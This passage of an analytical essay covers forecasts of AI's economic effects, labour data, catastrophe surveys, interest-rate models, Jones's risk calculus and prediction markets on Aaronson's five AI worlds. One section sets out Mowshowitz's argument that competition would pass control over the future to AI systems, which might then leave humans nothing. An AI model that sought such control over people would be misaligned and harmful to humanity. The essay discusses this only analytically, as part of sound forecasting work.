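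The calculation also combines slow and moderate progress, so it counts disagreement about which of the two will happen as disagreement about their effects. Economists differ widely on which is more likely, but they expect growth in the two scenarios to differ by only 0.6 percentage points. By a rough estimate, disagreement about which scenario will happen accounts for about 2 percent of the variance in near-term growth forecasts, too little to change the conclusion.

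The forecasts for 2050 have a more serious problem, because the scenarios specify what AI can do in 2030 but not in the 20 years after that. Two economists could both assume rapid progress until 2030, but one might expect AI to stall afterwards and the other might expect robots to take over nearly all physical work by 2045. In the study's results, this would count as a disagreement about economics, although it is about AI. The evidence against Cunningham is therefore stronger for 2030 than for 2050, even though disagreement about effects appears larger for 2050.

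Karger and colleagues point out a similar problem within the scenarios, since people who assumed rapid progress may have imagined different combinations of AI abilities. They think this mattered little because participants who departed from the descriptions usually assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

Cunningham also noted in October 2025 that forecasters on the website Metaculus expected rapid progress in AI but fairly flat economic trends. He suggested this might come from averaging over very different possible futures. Averaging can't be the main explanation for the forecasts of the economists in the survey, because they expected fairly ordinary growth even when told to assume rapid progress.

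### What economists and the public want governments to do

Participants also said whether they would support six policies with at most minor changes. Four of them dealt directly with workers' jobs and incomes:

| | Economists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining grants of up to $25,000 a year for two years for displaced workers | 71.8% | 78.5% |
| Unemployment benefits of 75% of previous salary for up to 18 months for workers displaced by automation | 62.3% | 64.0% |
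| A basic income of $1,000 a month for every adult | 37.4% | 47.9% |
| A guaranteed federal job paying at least $15 an hour | 13.7% | 57.1% |

Economists and the public nearly agree about help for people who lose their jobs, but the public is four times as likely to support a job guarantee. Different expectations can't explain much of that gap, because the public's overall forecasts for growth and participation were close to the economists'.

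Economists' support for a policy also depends on more than the effects they predict. They expected the job guarantee to raise participation more than any other policy, but 56.8 percent opposed it. An economist might not want to maximise the participation rate, partly because it counts people in government jobs that produce little of value.

Economists expected retraining to raise labor force participation in 2030 by half a percentage point overall and by 1 point if AI progress is rapid. That 1 point, about 2.8 million people, would offset nearly half of the 2.2-point difference between the rapid and slow scenarios. Several economists doubted that retraining could keep up if AI learned new jobs faster than people did.

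Economists were almost evenly divided on a basic income, with 37.4 percent in favour and 38.2 percent against. They thought it would reduce labour force participation by 2 percentage points, and they worried about the 15 percent sales tax that would pay for it. The first objection is weaker if machines do most work, because discouraging people from working matters less when there are fewer jobs. But the survey question didn't specify a scenario, so we can't tell how many economists would change their minds if AI progress were rapid. Some respondents wrote that a basic income would become inevitable in that case.

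### What the job market shows so far

The scenarios describe what AI can do, so jobs data can't directly show which one is coming true. The data can help test forecasts of how those abilities affect employment. If AI becomes as capable as in the moderate scenario and employment barely changes, the economists' caution will look justified.

Young workers are the most disputed case. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), cited by Karger and colleagues, found that in the jobs most exposed to AI, employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 had fallen 13 percent relative to other workers. Pay in those jobs rose, which would fit firms employing fewer but more experienced people. Their August 2026 update put the shortfall at 19 percent, though its title begins "No Widespread Displacement".

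Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline among young workers in Denmark, but it had no clear connection with whether their employers had adopted generative AI. If AI were replacing these workers directly, the decline should be larger at firms that use it. Lower demand or changes in how firms organise work could explain the decline instead. The Danish result is a good reason to doubt that AI caused the whole gap, but it doesn't rule out indirect effects. For example, a firm that hasn't yet adopted AI might hire fewer juniors because it expects AI to do their work soon.

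Broader measures show less change. Gimbel and colleagues found in 2025 that the mix of occupations in the US was roughly stable. Davis, at the Dallas Fed, found in February 2026 that employment in the most exposed industries had grown more slowly than elsewhere since late 2022, but that wages there hadn't fallen. These findings are compatible with a large effect on beginners. If young people in exposed jobs made up 2 percent of all workers, a 19 percent shortfall among them would be less than 0.4 percent of total employment, and some of those people would have found other work.

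The economists forecast that unemployment among people aged 20 to 24 will be 9 percent in 2030 if AI progress is slow and 11 percent if it is rapid. An ordinary recession could easily cause a difference of that size, so the two scenarios would be hard to tell apart at first.

Overall labour force participation fell from 62.6 percent in January 2025 to about 62 percent in February 2026. If that pace continued, it would be just below 60 percent by the start of 2030, between the economists' forecasts for the moderate and rapid scenarios. However, 13 months is too short to establish a trend, and ageing and lower immigration could also explain the fall.

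## Whether larger impact means more extreme outcomes

The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey expected rapid AI progress to make the United States richer, more unequal and slightly less satisfied. Some writers think a mixed result like this becomes less likely as AI's impact grows, because they expect a large enough change to be either very good or very bad. Aaronson and Barak assume this in their five worlds but don't argue for it. If this is true, a forecaster who learned that AI would change everything could stop planning for mixed outcomes, though she still wouldn't know whether to expect a good or a bad one.

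### The case for an empty middle

Nate Silver's chart divides outcomes at each level of the TRS by how good or bad they would be. At level 10, he gives about even odds to a very good outcome and a very bad one. Mowshowitz agrees that the result at that level would be one or the other, but he thinks the odds of a good one are worse than even. If AI stopped at level 7, Mowshowitz would be at least 90 percent confident of a substantially good outcome. At level 8, he gives the very best outcomes more than a 70 percent chance.

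Mowshowitz doesn't set out his argument in steps, but it seems to run like this:

1. AI at level 10 includes systems smarter than people.
2. People and companies that hand decisions to these systems beat those that don't, so control over the future soon passes to the AIs.
3. People can then no longer earn or defend their share of the world's resources, so their fate depends on what the AIs do.
4. AIs that wanted people to flourish could give them almost anything. AIs that didn't would have little reason to leave them the land and energy they live on.
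5. The result is therefore either very good or very bad.

Mowshowitz thinks competition would shift control to AIs even if developers learned to make each one do exactly what its owner wants, because owners who kept making decisions themselves would lose to rivals who let AIs decide.

The step about what AIs want is weaker. Mowshowitz himself lists, among the arguments for optimism, that a good life for humans might take so few resources that AIs would allow it. An AI that cared only slightly about people might leave them the Earth and take the rest of the galaxy. Most people alive at the time might call that a good outcome, but someone who judges a future by how much of its potential it achieves could call it a disaster.

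A larger impact clearly widens the range of possible outcomes, since a minor invention like the microwave oven can't kill everyone, but middling outcomes can still be the most likely. Suppose AI has 100 independent effects of equal size, each as likely to be good as bad. On a scale from −100 to 100, the total will be within 10 points of zero nearly three-quarters of the time. If a single cause makes the effects either all good or all bad, the total will always be −100 or 100. Middling outcomes therefore become unlikely only if something like control over the AIs determines whether almost all the other effects are good or bad. That is plausible at level 10 on Silver's definition, but there is no obvious reason to expect it at level 8.

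Mowshowitz already gives the best outcomes more than a 70 percent chance at level 8, so for him a move to level 10 mainly changes which extreme to expect, rather than making middling outcomes less likely.

He also complains that people who tell him AI will turn out fine are mostly arguing that it won't reach level 10, and that few of them claim level 10 would go well. Their dispute with him is then about magnitude, though it sounds like one about valence, and he would like the sceptics to say so.

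### Mixed results, gradual change and institutions

Large changes in the past have had mixed results. Agriculture, a level 9 technology on Silver's scale, allowed far more people to live. But as Moorhouse and MacAskill point out, most people since then have lived in societies with grave injustices. Whether such a change counts as middling depends partly on the standard used to judge it. Adding up gains and losses will often give a total near the middle, while treating freedom as a requirement, as Barak does, will give more extreme verdicts.

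A defender of the empty middle can reply that people stayed in charge after they invented farming, so history provides no evidence of what happens when they lose control. The reply is fair, but it supports the claim only for futures in which people might lose control. It gives no reason to expect extreme outcomes from AI just because its impact is as large as farming's.

Gradual change also makes middling results more likely, because people can stop or repair what goes wrong. A company that replaces its accountants with AI can hire them back after a bad year, but it may not be able to after 20 years, when few people have the training. Slow change protects people only while they can still reverse it. Mowshowitz's argument doesn't depend on a sudden event either, since competition could transfer control to AI one decision at a time.

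Institutions might correct the worst effects even when change is fast. In the Mercatus Center's podcast interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), the host David Beckworth discusses an essay, widely shared that February, about a spiral in which AI destroys office jobs, laid-off workers spend less, and companies respond by automating more. Beckworth thinks mass unemployment would create political movements long before the spiral finished, and that Congress would act, perhaps by sending people money. Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, doubts the spiral because somebody has to receive the income from whatever the machines produce. But he calls sharing that income a very hard problem and has no clear picture of how governments would do it.

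Beckworth's argument works best where voters keep their power, but AI could weaken the institutions that are supposed to adapt. In the LEAP survey of May and June 2026, published by the Forecasting Research Institute, if AI progress is rapid, the median expert sees a roughly 25 percent chance that two of the eight largest democracies will have become authoritarian by 2040.

### Forecasts of AI's risks and benefits

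That survey, LEAP's ninth wave, also covered catastrophes. The tenth wave, which ran from 16 June to 7 July, covered benefits, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives the results. Both waves asked for forecasts under slow and rapid progress by 2030. A catastrophe here means that AI causes the deaths of more than 10 percent of the world's people within five years. The median expert's answers were:

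| | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |

Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress makes a catastrophe more likely because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to compulsory safeguards before one that large happened.

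The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 AI will cause a smaller disaster, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70 percent. They most often had in mind cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. But a power grid failure might lead only to better rules for power grids, not to government controls on AI that can help design pathogens.

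Governments might also act without waiting for a disaster. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, Britain or the EU would restrict the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered a halt to foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The order didn't count as a restriction on first release because Anthropic had already released the models.

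The experts attributed about two-thirds of the century's risk of global catastrophe to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30 percent if it is slow. Those who gave AI a large share argued that it will be involved in almost every kind of catastrophe. Others thought that dangers unrelated to AI would remain substantial.

The health forecasts are modest for a world in which AI surpasses people at most tasks. Many forecasters doubted that new treatments would quickly reduce deaths from the three diseases, because those deaths result mainly from poverty and bad health systems. Several thought AI might help by reducing poverty. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert expected advanced economies to grow 5 percent a year in 2050, more than double their recent pace. The median forecast for developing economies was close to 6 percent, roughly their growth rate in the 2000s. Some forecasters feared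 that robots would bring factories back to rich countries and close off the usual route out of poverty.

Forecasters expect average life satisfaction to barely change. The world average was 5.44 out of 10 in 2025, and for most groups and scenarios the median forecast for 2040 is about 5.5 or 5.6. No median is above 6.1. Forecasters pointed out that the average hardly moved during the 2008 financial crisis or the Covid-19 pandemic. Some also expected the wealth from AI to go to a few people, or many people to lose their sense of purpose.

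Together, the two waves support the claim that a larger impact brings both greater benefits and greater danger. They don't support the claim that it rules out moderate outcomes, because the experts expect that in a rapid-progress world a catastrophe probably won't happen and people will live longer but be about as satisfied as now. This evidence is limited, though, because a forecaster who expected life satisfaction to either rise or fall sharply might still give a median estimate near 5.5.

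The benefits and risks can also be compared in lives. Rapid progress adds 8 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe by 2100. Such a catastrophe would kill at least 800 million people at today's population, so the extra risk amounts to at least 64 million expected deaths. Rapid progress also prevents about 1.15 million deaths a year from the three diseases by 2050, which would add up to about 57 million by 2100 if that rate stayed constant. The two totals are close, but the first is a minimum and the second leaves out every other disease, so the comparison doesn't settle whether the benefit or the risk is larger.

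### Why good and bad futures could both raise interest rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that investors' expectations of very advanced AI should show up in real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation. They expect rates to rise whether investors foresee prosperity or extinction. In the simplest model, the real interest rate is

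r = ρ + h + γg

Here ρ is people's impatience, h is the yearly chance of extinction and g is the growth rate of consumption. Risk aversion, γ, measures how quickly extra money becomes less valuable as people get richer. Chow and colleagues include h in ρ, but separating them makes the argument clearer.

Someone who lends money for a year wants compensation for waiting (ρ) and for the chance that nobody will be alive to spend the repayment (h). If she expects to be richer next year, she also wants compensation because the repayment will matter less to her than the same money does now (γg).

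Suppose that ρ is 1 percent and γ is 1. If investors expect 10 percent growth and no risk of extinction, the interest rate is 1 + 0 + 10, or 11 percent. If they expect 2 percent growth and an 8 percent chance of extinction each year, it is 1 + 8 + 2, which is also 11 percent. An 11 percent rate would therefore suggest that investors expected an enormous impact, but it wouldn't show whether they expected a good one. Stock prices don't separate magnitude from valence either. Extinction would make shares worthless, while fast growth would raise both future profits and the interest rate at which investors discount them, so share prices could rise or fall.

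An 8 percent yearly hazard is extreme, since it implies a better than even chance of extinction within ten years. The risks most experts expect would be much harder to see in interest rates. Attendees at the AI safety summit gave a median of 25 percent for extinction or disempowerment before 2100. Even a 25 percent chance of extinction alone, spread evenly over the rest of the century, would add only about 0.4 percentage points to the rate. The 5 percent growth that LEAP's experts expect with rapid progress would add about 3 points compared with 2 percent growth. Interest rates are therefore a much better measure of expected fast growth than of expected extinction, unless investors think extinction would come soon.

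Real interest rates do seem to rise with expected growth. Chow and colleagues used bonds whose payments rise with inflation, along with professional forecasts for up to 89 countries, and found higher real rates where forecasters expected faster growth. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher long-term real rates also tended to come before faster growth. Earlier studies found a weaker link or none, but they mostly estimated expected inflation from past inflation, and such estimates can be badly wrong when inflation is changing.

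In the forum post that preceded their paper, Chow and colleagues noted that real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that time or markets were badly underestimating it. Rates have since risen, and when Halperin spoke to the Mercatus Center at the end of March 2026, the 30-year real rate was 2.75 percent, the highest for at least 20 years but not unusual by historical standards. He took this as evidence that investors don't expect growth of 30 percent a year any time soon. He thought a rise in growth to 5 percent would be hard to detect from interest rates, because monetary policy and borrowing to build data centres also raise them.

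### Why rates could fall instead

Expecting faster growth doesn't always make people save less. Decker (2025), in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, points out that growth also brings better and entirely new goods. If money will buy things in 2040 that nobody can buy now, people might want to save more, and interest rates would fall. Chow and colleagues accept this exception and add another for people who care only about being richer than their neighbours. Growth that lifts everyone equally would give them no reason to save less. In both cases, the prospect of extinction would still raise interest rates.

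Uncertainty also lowers rates, which is a particular problem if AI's effects are likely to be extreme. Suppose γ is 1 and people think their consumption is equally likely to double or halve over the next ten years, an average increase of 25 percent. An extra dollar would be worth half as much as today if their consumption doubled and twice as much if it halved, or 1.25 times as much on average. They would be so keen to save for the bad future that the real rate would be about −1.2 percent a year. If they were instead certain of a 25 percent increase, the rate would be about 3.2 percent.

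If investors came to believe that AI would make people either very rich or very poor, interest rates could fall even though the expected impact was huge, because people would save more in case they ended up poor. A higher risk of extinction would push rates up instead, because people have less reason to save for a future they may not live to see.

Bond markets have moved in the direction that the simple formula doesn't predict. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines US government bonds around the dates of 30 major model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields, the interest rates that bonds pay buyers, fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around the 17 releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general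 AI sooner, with no clear change around the other 13.

If γ is 2, the average release would imply that investors lowered either their forecast of annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or an end to scarcity) by 0.098 points. The second possibility can't be the whole explanation, because the relative price of ordinary and inflation-protected bonds changed at longer maturities. Extinction would make both kinds of bond equally worthless, so a change in extinction risk alone wouldn't affect their relative price.

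Slower expected growth would be a strange response to good news about AI, so Andrews and Farboodi consider other explanations. AI might shift wealth towards people who own shares and leave the buyers of safe bonds expecting to consume less. It might also give more money to rich households, which save a lot, or improve the government's finances, making its debt safer. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes Caleb Maresca on his model of unequal gains, in which growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. In the model, the extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6 to over 20 percent.

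The bond evidence is suggestive but not strong. Other news moved markets in the same weeks, including the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank four days before the releases of 14 March 2023. The fall in yields around the 17 encouraging releases remains statistically significant if any one date is left out, but not if certain groups of two or three are. Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take transformative AI seriously, but they don't claim to know what kind of change investors expect.

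Company spending is another possible sign of magnitude. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, report that the five largest US technology firms put $380 billion into capital spending in 2025 and are likely to spend about twice that in 2026. These firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. The spending is evidence that they expect AI to matter a great deal, but it is poor evidence about valence, since a data centre can be profitable whether or not the workers it replaces find new jobs.

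### Jones's dilemma

If the futures with the largest gains are also the most dangerous, people have to decide how much danger the gains are worth. The Stanford economist Charles Jones turns this decision into a calculation in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023).

In Jones's simplest model, using AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent chance of extinction each year. Jones says he made up the 1 percent. A year of life is worth about $250,000 to a typical American, or about six times the $40,000 she consumes in a year. Her expected loss from another year of AI is therefore 1 percent of six years' consumption, or 6 percent of one year's. This is less than the 10 percent gain, so she should continue. But as she gets richer, a year of life becomes worth more to her compared with extra consumption. When it is worth ten times a year's consumption, the expected loss equals the gain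 and she should stop.

How soon that happens depends on risk aversion:

- If γ is 1, people should use AI for 40 years. They end up 55 times as rich, after running a one in three risk of extinction.
- If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and have run a 4 percent risk.

If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, each year of using AI costs 12 percent of a year's consumption from the start and adds only 10 percent. People should then never use AI, whichever value of γ is right.

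Risk aversion matters so much because it determines whether money can keep making life better. Jones gives death a value of 0 and today's average American life a value of 6. If risk aversion (γ) is 2, no amount of money can raise that value above 7. Unlimited wealth would then justify at most a one in seven chance of death, since a six in seven chance of a life valued at 7 is worth 6, the same as life today. If γ is 1, the value of life has no upper limit, and unlimited wealth would justify any gamble short of certain extinction, a conclusion Jones finds unappealing.

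His second model treats AI as a single decision with a single risk, and compares it with a world where consumption grows 2 percent a year anyway. It also considers the possibility that AI halves the death rate and so raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the largest extinction risk worth taking:

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Unlimited wealth at once | Unlimited wealth and longer lives |
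|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

For people with γ of 2 or 3, longer life justifies far more risk than unlimited wealth does, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra money does. Jones discounts future years by 2 percent a year, 1 point for impatience and 1 point for the ordinary chance of dying. At that rate, an endless series of equally good years is worth 50 years of life today. If AI halves the death rate, the discount falls to 1.5 percent and the series is worth about 67 years. A 75 percent chance of 67 years is worth about 50 years, so longer life alone justifies a risk of up to 25 percent.

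Experts forecast much smaller gains than a doubling. LEAP's median expert expects Americans to live 95 years in 2100 with rapid progress and 85 with slow progress. By the same calculation, those ten years would justify an extinction risk of about 6 percent, which is an overestimate because Jones's model assumes people get the longer lives immediately.

Caring more about the distant future can raise or lower the acceptable risk of extinction. When Jones discounts the future less, with γ at 2, the acceptable risk for unlimited wealth falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, because extinction would destroy more value. If AI also doubles lifespans, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30.4 to 91.2 percent. Longer lives mean more people are alive at any one time, and Jones's social planner adds up everyone's welfare for ever. Someone who doesn't think a larger population makes the world better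 will not accept the 91.2 percent figure.

People who consume different amounts would also disagree about the gamble. If γ is 2 in the first model, the average American should accept a yearly extinction risk of up to about 1.7 percent in return for 10 percent growth. Someone who consumes half as much should accept up to 4 percent, and someone who consumes twice as much should accept less than 0.8 percent. Extinction would affect everyone, so any decision about AI imposes some people's preferences on the rest.

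### Doubts about the calculation

The right value of γ is uncertain. Chow and colleagues use a related measure, which they note economists usually put between 0.2 and 2, corresponding to a γ between 0.5 and 5. As γ rises across that range, Jones's limit on acceptable risk for immediate unlimited wealth falls from 100 percent to below 2.6 percent, so a government can't decide whether to go ahead from the model alone. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), using a different model, also finds that the acceptable risk is extremely sensitive to risk aversion, but concludes that society spends far too little on making AI safe even if people are fairly tolerant of risk.

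Jones's model leaves out spending on safety and the option of delaying AI. He acknowledges that it may be best to delay AI until further delay would no longer reduce the danger. Based on his numbers, even a small reduction in risk could justify a delay. With γ of 2, AI that brings 10 percent growth and 200-year lives, and an extinction risk of 10 percent, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by about half a percentage point. The 90-day wait that Amodei has suggested would need to lower it by little more than a tenth of a point. Someone could therefore think that AI is worth a 10 percent risk and still want to delay it.

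Jones also treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10 percent of the population, since each person's chance of dying is the same. He notes that many people would see extinction as worse, so their limits would be lower than his.

The model's most important assumption for the claim about extremes is that AI either kills everyone or makes the average person richer, and sometimes longer-lived, with no outcomes in between. Jones leaves out surveillance, dictatorship and unequal gains. If AI doubled total income but cut workers' pay, as in some models by Korinek and others, a worker without shares would be risking extinction for a smaller income. No value of γ would make that worthwhile unless she also lived longer.

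## Whether a class of futures can be forecast and scored

Jones made up the 1 percent yearly chance of extinction in his first model. A better number would have to come from people who forecast whole classes of futures, and their forecasts can only be as good as the classes. Someone must also be able to tell, perhaps decades later, which class came true.

### What a typology needs

Combining conditional forecasts requires classes that cover every case and don't overlap. To score the forecasts, people must also be able to tell afterwards which class the outcome belongs to.

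If a class is missing, forecasters have to assign its probability to other classes. Someone who expects an enormous change with mixed results, which fits none of the five worlds, has to raise her probabilities for Singularia and the others, and readers won't know that she did. If classes overlap, as Futurama and Singularia do when one follows the other, honestly reported probabilities can add up to more than 100 percent.

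A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number, and a good one rewards people for reporting what they believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives an example of a bad one, in which the score is the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. Someone who thinks an event is 80 percent likely would score 0.68 on average by saying so (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), but 0.8 by claiming to be certain. If the rule instead gives a penalty equal to the square of the error, the same forecaster does better by being honest, because the average penalty is 0.16 for saying 80 percent and 0.2 for saying 100.

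Even a good scoring rule reveals little about a single forecast. A person who gave 30 percent to the world that came about may have been better informed than one who gave it 60 percent. It takes roughly a hundred resolved questions to tell whether someone who keeps saying 70 percent should have been saying 60, and the question of which of the five worlds comes about will resolve only once.

### Betting on the five worlds

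Three forecasting questions use the five worlds. Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024) resolves on 1 January 2050. Two markets on Manifold, where people trade a play currency called mana, resolve in 2150. This section calls them the "AI world" and "AI future" markets, after their titles.

Fixing a date helps with overlap, because a judge can look at the world on that day and ignore what it might become later. The other conditions are harder to meet. In the "AI world" market, a Manifold trader asked whether AI-Fizzle would cover a world war that made everyone stop working on superintelligence. Another asked what would happen if there were several AI gods and only some were benevolent. In the "AI future" market, Manifold's *Which AI future will we get?*, traders wondered how anyone would know that AI had caused a dystopia if ordinary automation had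 done much of the damage, with AI in the background.

If no option fits, the creator of the "AI future" market will choose the closest one, and may split the payout in an edge case. The classes therefore cover every outcome, but the difficult cases depend on the creator's judgment.

In 2025, the probabilities were:

| | Metaculus, 2050 | "AI world", 2150 | "AI future", 2150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | 11.8% | 10% | 6% |
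| Futurama | 27.1% | 36% | 36% |
| AI-Dystopia | 24.7% | 9% | 9% |
| Singularia | 20% | 38% | 19% |
| Paperclipalypse | 16.5% | 7% | 30% |
| People taking part | 230 | 77 | 69 |

These figures predate the new models and hacking incidents of 2026. Accrue's *Manifold Creator*, a list of markets from June 2026, lists the "AI future" market as still open with 117 traders, so its prices have probably changed since then.

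The two Manifold markets have almost the same question about the same year, and they give similar probabilities that AI's impact will be very large. Singularia and Paperclipalypse, the two worlds in which civilisation changes beyond recognition, add up to 45 percent in one market and 49 percent in the other. The probabilities differ much more on whether that change will be good. Singularia is more than five times as likely as Paperclipalypse in the "AI world" market, while Paperclipalypse is more likely in the "AI future" market.

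The Metaculus and "AI world" figures can't both be right either. If humans are extinct in 2050, they will still be extinct in 2150, so the chance of extinction can't be 16.5 percent by 2050 and only 7 percent by 2150.

### Few traders, distant dates and nobody left to collect

When few people trade, each of them can move the price a long way. These are prices in the "AI future" market on four occasions:

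| Traders | 44 | 51 | 55 | 69 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total traded (mana) | 2,655 | 3,275 | 3,626 | 5,804 |
| AI-Fizzle | 5% | 20% | 0.7% | 6% |
| AI-Dystopia | 31% | 9% | 18% | 9% |
| Paperclipalypse | 22% | 16% | 9% | 30% |

On Manifold, the market price for human extinction fell by more than half on less than 1,000 mana of trading, as the number of traders rose from 44 to 55. A price that moves so far on so little trading mostly reflects who happened to trade. In the "AI world" market, one purchase of 2,000 mana made up a fifth of all trading.

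Metaculus has no trading, but its figures have also moved a lot. With 195 forecasters on this question, AI-Fizzle stood at 29.5 percent and Paperclipalypse at 7.7 percent. With 230, AI-Fizzle had fallen to 11.8 percent and Paperclipalypse had more than doubled.

Betting real money doesn't necessarily make forecasts accurate. Scott Alexander's blog post *Mantic Monday 1/29/24* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024) discusses PredictIt, a real-money market that still priced a Trump landslide at about 9 percent long after the media had called the 2020 election for Biden. High fees, long waits and legal limits on betting gave well-informed traders little reason to correct the price.

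The wait until 2150 is a much greater deterrent. Someone who knew for certain that Futurama was coming could buy a share for 36 mana and collect 100 in 2150, a return of about 0.8 percent a year. Trading on the gap between the two Manifold markets would return even less. A trader could buy a share in Paperclipalypse for 7 mana in the "AI world" market and a share against it for 70 in the "AI future" market. If both judges reached the same verdict, the trader would collect 100 for the 77 spent whatever happened, a return of about 0.2 percent a year. One trader noticed that the markets were duplicates and joked about making this trade "in 120 years".

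Traders can still make money sooner by guessing which way the price will move. When someone asked what the point of betting was, another trader answered that the perceived probability might go up. But someone who bets for that reason is forecasting other traders' opinions, not the state of the world in 2150.

When a market is resolved by judgement, traders have to predict the judges' opinions as well as the future. The "AI world" market depends on the opinions of Manifold's moderators in 2150, so traders have to predict what people not yet born will think is good. One trader in the "AI future" market joked that if AI-Dystopia came, somebody would force the market to resolve as Singularia. This is a real flaw, since a government that controls everyone's speech also controls the moderators. The creator of the "AI future" market plans to use the market's own prices to help decide the resolution,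 which gives traders who expect this a reason to back whichever world is already ahead.

A winning share in Paperclipalypse pays out when nobody is alive to spend it. Traders who cared only about winnings would bet against it, since that pays in every future where mana is still worth something. They would push its price towards zero, however likely they thought extinction was. A price of 30 percent shows that at least some traders were stating an opinion instead. A reply to Kendiukhov's *AI doom markets* makes the same point about similar markets and calls them "mana-weighted polls".

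Financial arrangements can shorten the wait for a payout, but they can't make winning a bet on extinction useful to the winner. A reader of Astral Codex Ten suggested letting people convert future play money into present play money, so that $10 today could cover a $100 bet on 2050. Another reader asked what anyone could offer her after a "Paperclipalypse", in which AI kills everyone, that would be as good as $50 now. Someone else pointed out that Metaculus asks forecasters for their true beliefs and gives them a score and a track record instead of winnings. This removes the financial reason to lie about extinction, but forecasters who correctly predicted it wouldn't be alive to benefit from their track records, so honest answers depend on goodwill.

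### Asking what a panel will decide

Researchers can also score people on how well they predict each other's judgements. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes this for questions whose outcomes won't be known in time, such as those about long-range scenarios. The best evidence for this method comes from an experiment by Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), who randomly assigned forecasters to different scoring methods. Those who tried to predict other forecasters' answers were as accurate as those scored on the real outcomes, and both groups did better than a control group.

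LEAP uses a version of this idea for its slow, moderate and rapid scenarios. Participants forecast what percentage of the panel will say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matches the progress of AI. The Institute can then compare the forecasts with the vote. This differs somewhat from the 2021 experiment because participants predict how experts will describe future events, rather than what other forecasters think now.

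When Murphy and colleagues published the first results in November 2025, they presented the answers as probabilities, reporting that the average expert saw a 28 percent chance of slow progress and a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that the question hadn't asked for probabilities. A forecast that a candidate will win 55 percent of the vote doesn't mean she has a 55 percent chance of winning the election.

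To see the difference, suppose three forecasters all expect 28 percent of the panel to choose slow progress:

| Chance that progress is slow | Panellists choosing "slow" if it is | Panellists choosing "slow" if it isn't | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 28% | 28% |
| 20% | 80% | 15% | 28% |
| 40% | 55% | 10% | 28% |

Nobody could distinguish the forecasters in the top and bottom rows by their answers, although their beliefs differ. The first is sure that progress won't be slow but expects 28 percent of the panel to say it was. The second thinks slow progress is quite likely but expects the panel to be divided about it.

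The expected share of a panel that will give an answer equals the chance of that answer if the panel is certain to be unanimous. Bouchard gives the example of asking what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that a certain volcano has erupted, where the true answer will be close to 0 or 100. If the score penalises the square of the error, someone who sees a 28 percent chance of an eruption should answer 28, the weighted average of the two possibilities. If it penalises the size of the error, she should answer 0, because that is most likely to be right. A panel judging AI progress will be far from unanimous, so the original wording would not measure the chance even if the score penalised squared error.

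Connacher Murphy, one of the report's authors, replied to Bouchard that the numbers could be read as the chance that reality best matches a scenario. A forum author called titotal then argued against this reading in more detail and, by Bouchard's account, persuaded the Institute that it had made an error. By 2 December, the report instead described the average expert as expecting 23 percent of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The correction fixes the description, but the data may still be flawed because some participants may have misread the question and given a probability.

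In their later survey of economists, Karger and colleagues asked for the probability that a panel would judge each scenario the best match. This is closer to what most readers want to know, but it still includes the chance that the panel is wrong. Someone who gives rapid progress a 20 percent chance, and thinks the panel has a 10 percent chance of misjudging whether it happened, should answer 26 percent (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1).

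Bouchard first complained that even the slow scenario describes AGI or something close to it, and that the survey offered no scenario with little or no progress. Murphy answered that someone who expects less can still choose "slow" as the best match, but added that some participants thought the slow scenario had already come true in 2025. If people disagree that much about the present, they may well disagree about which scenario came true in 2030.

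### How dividing the possibilities changes the answer

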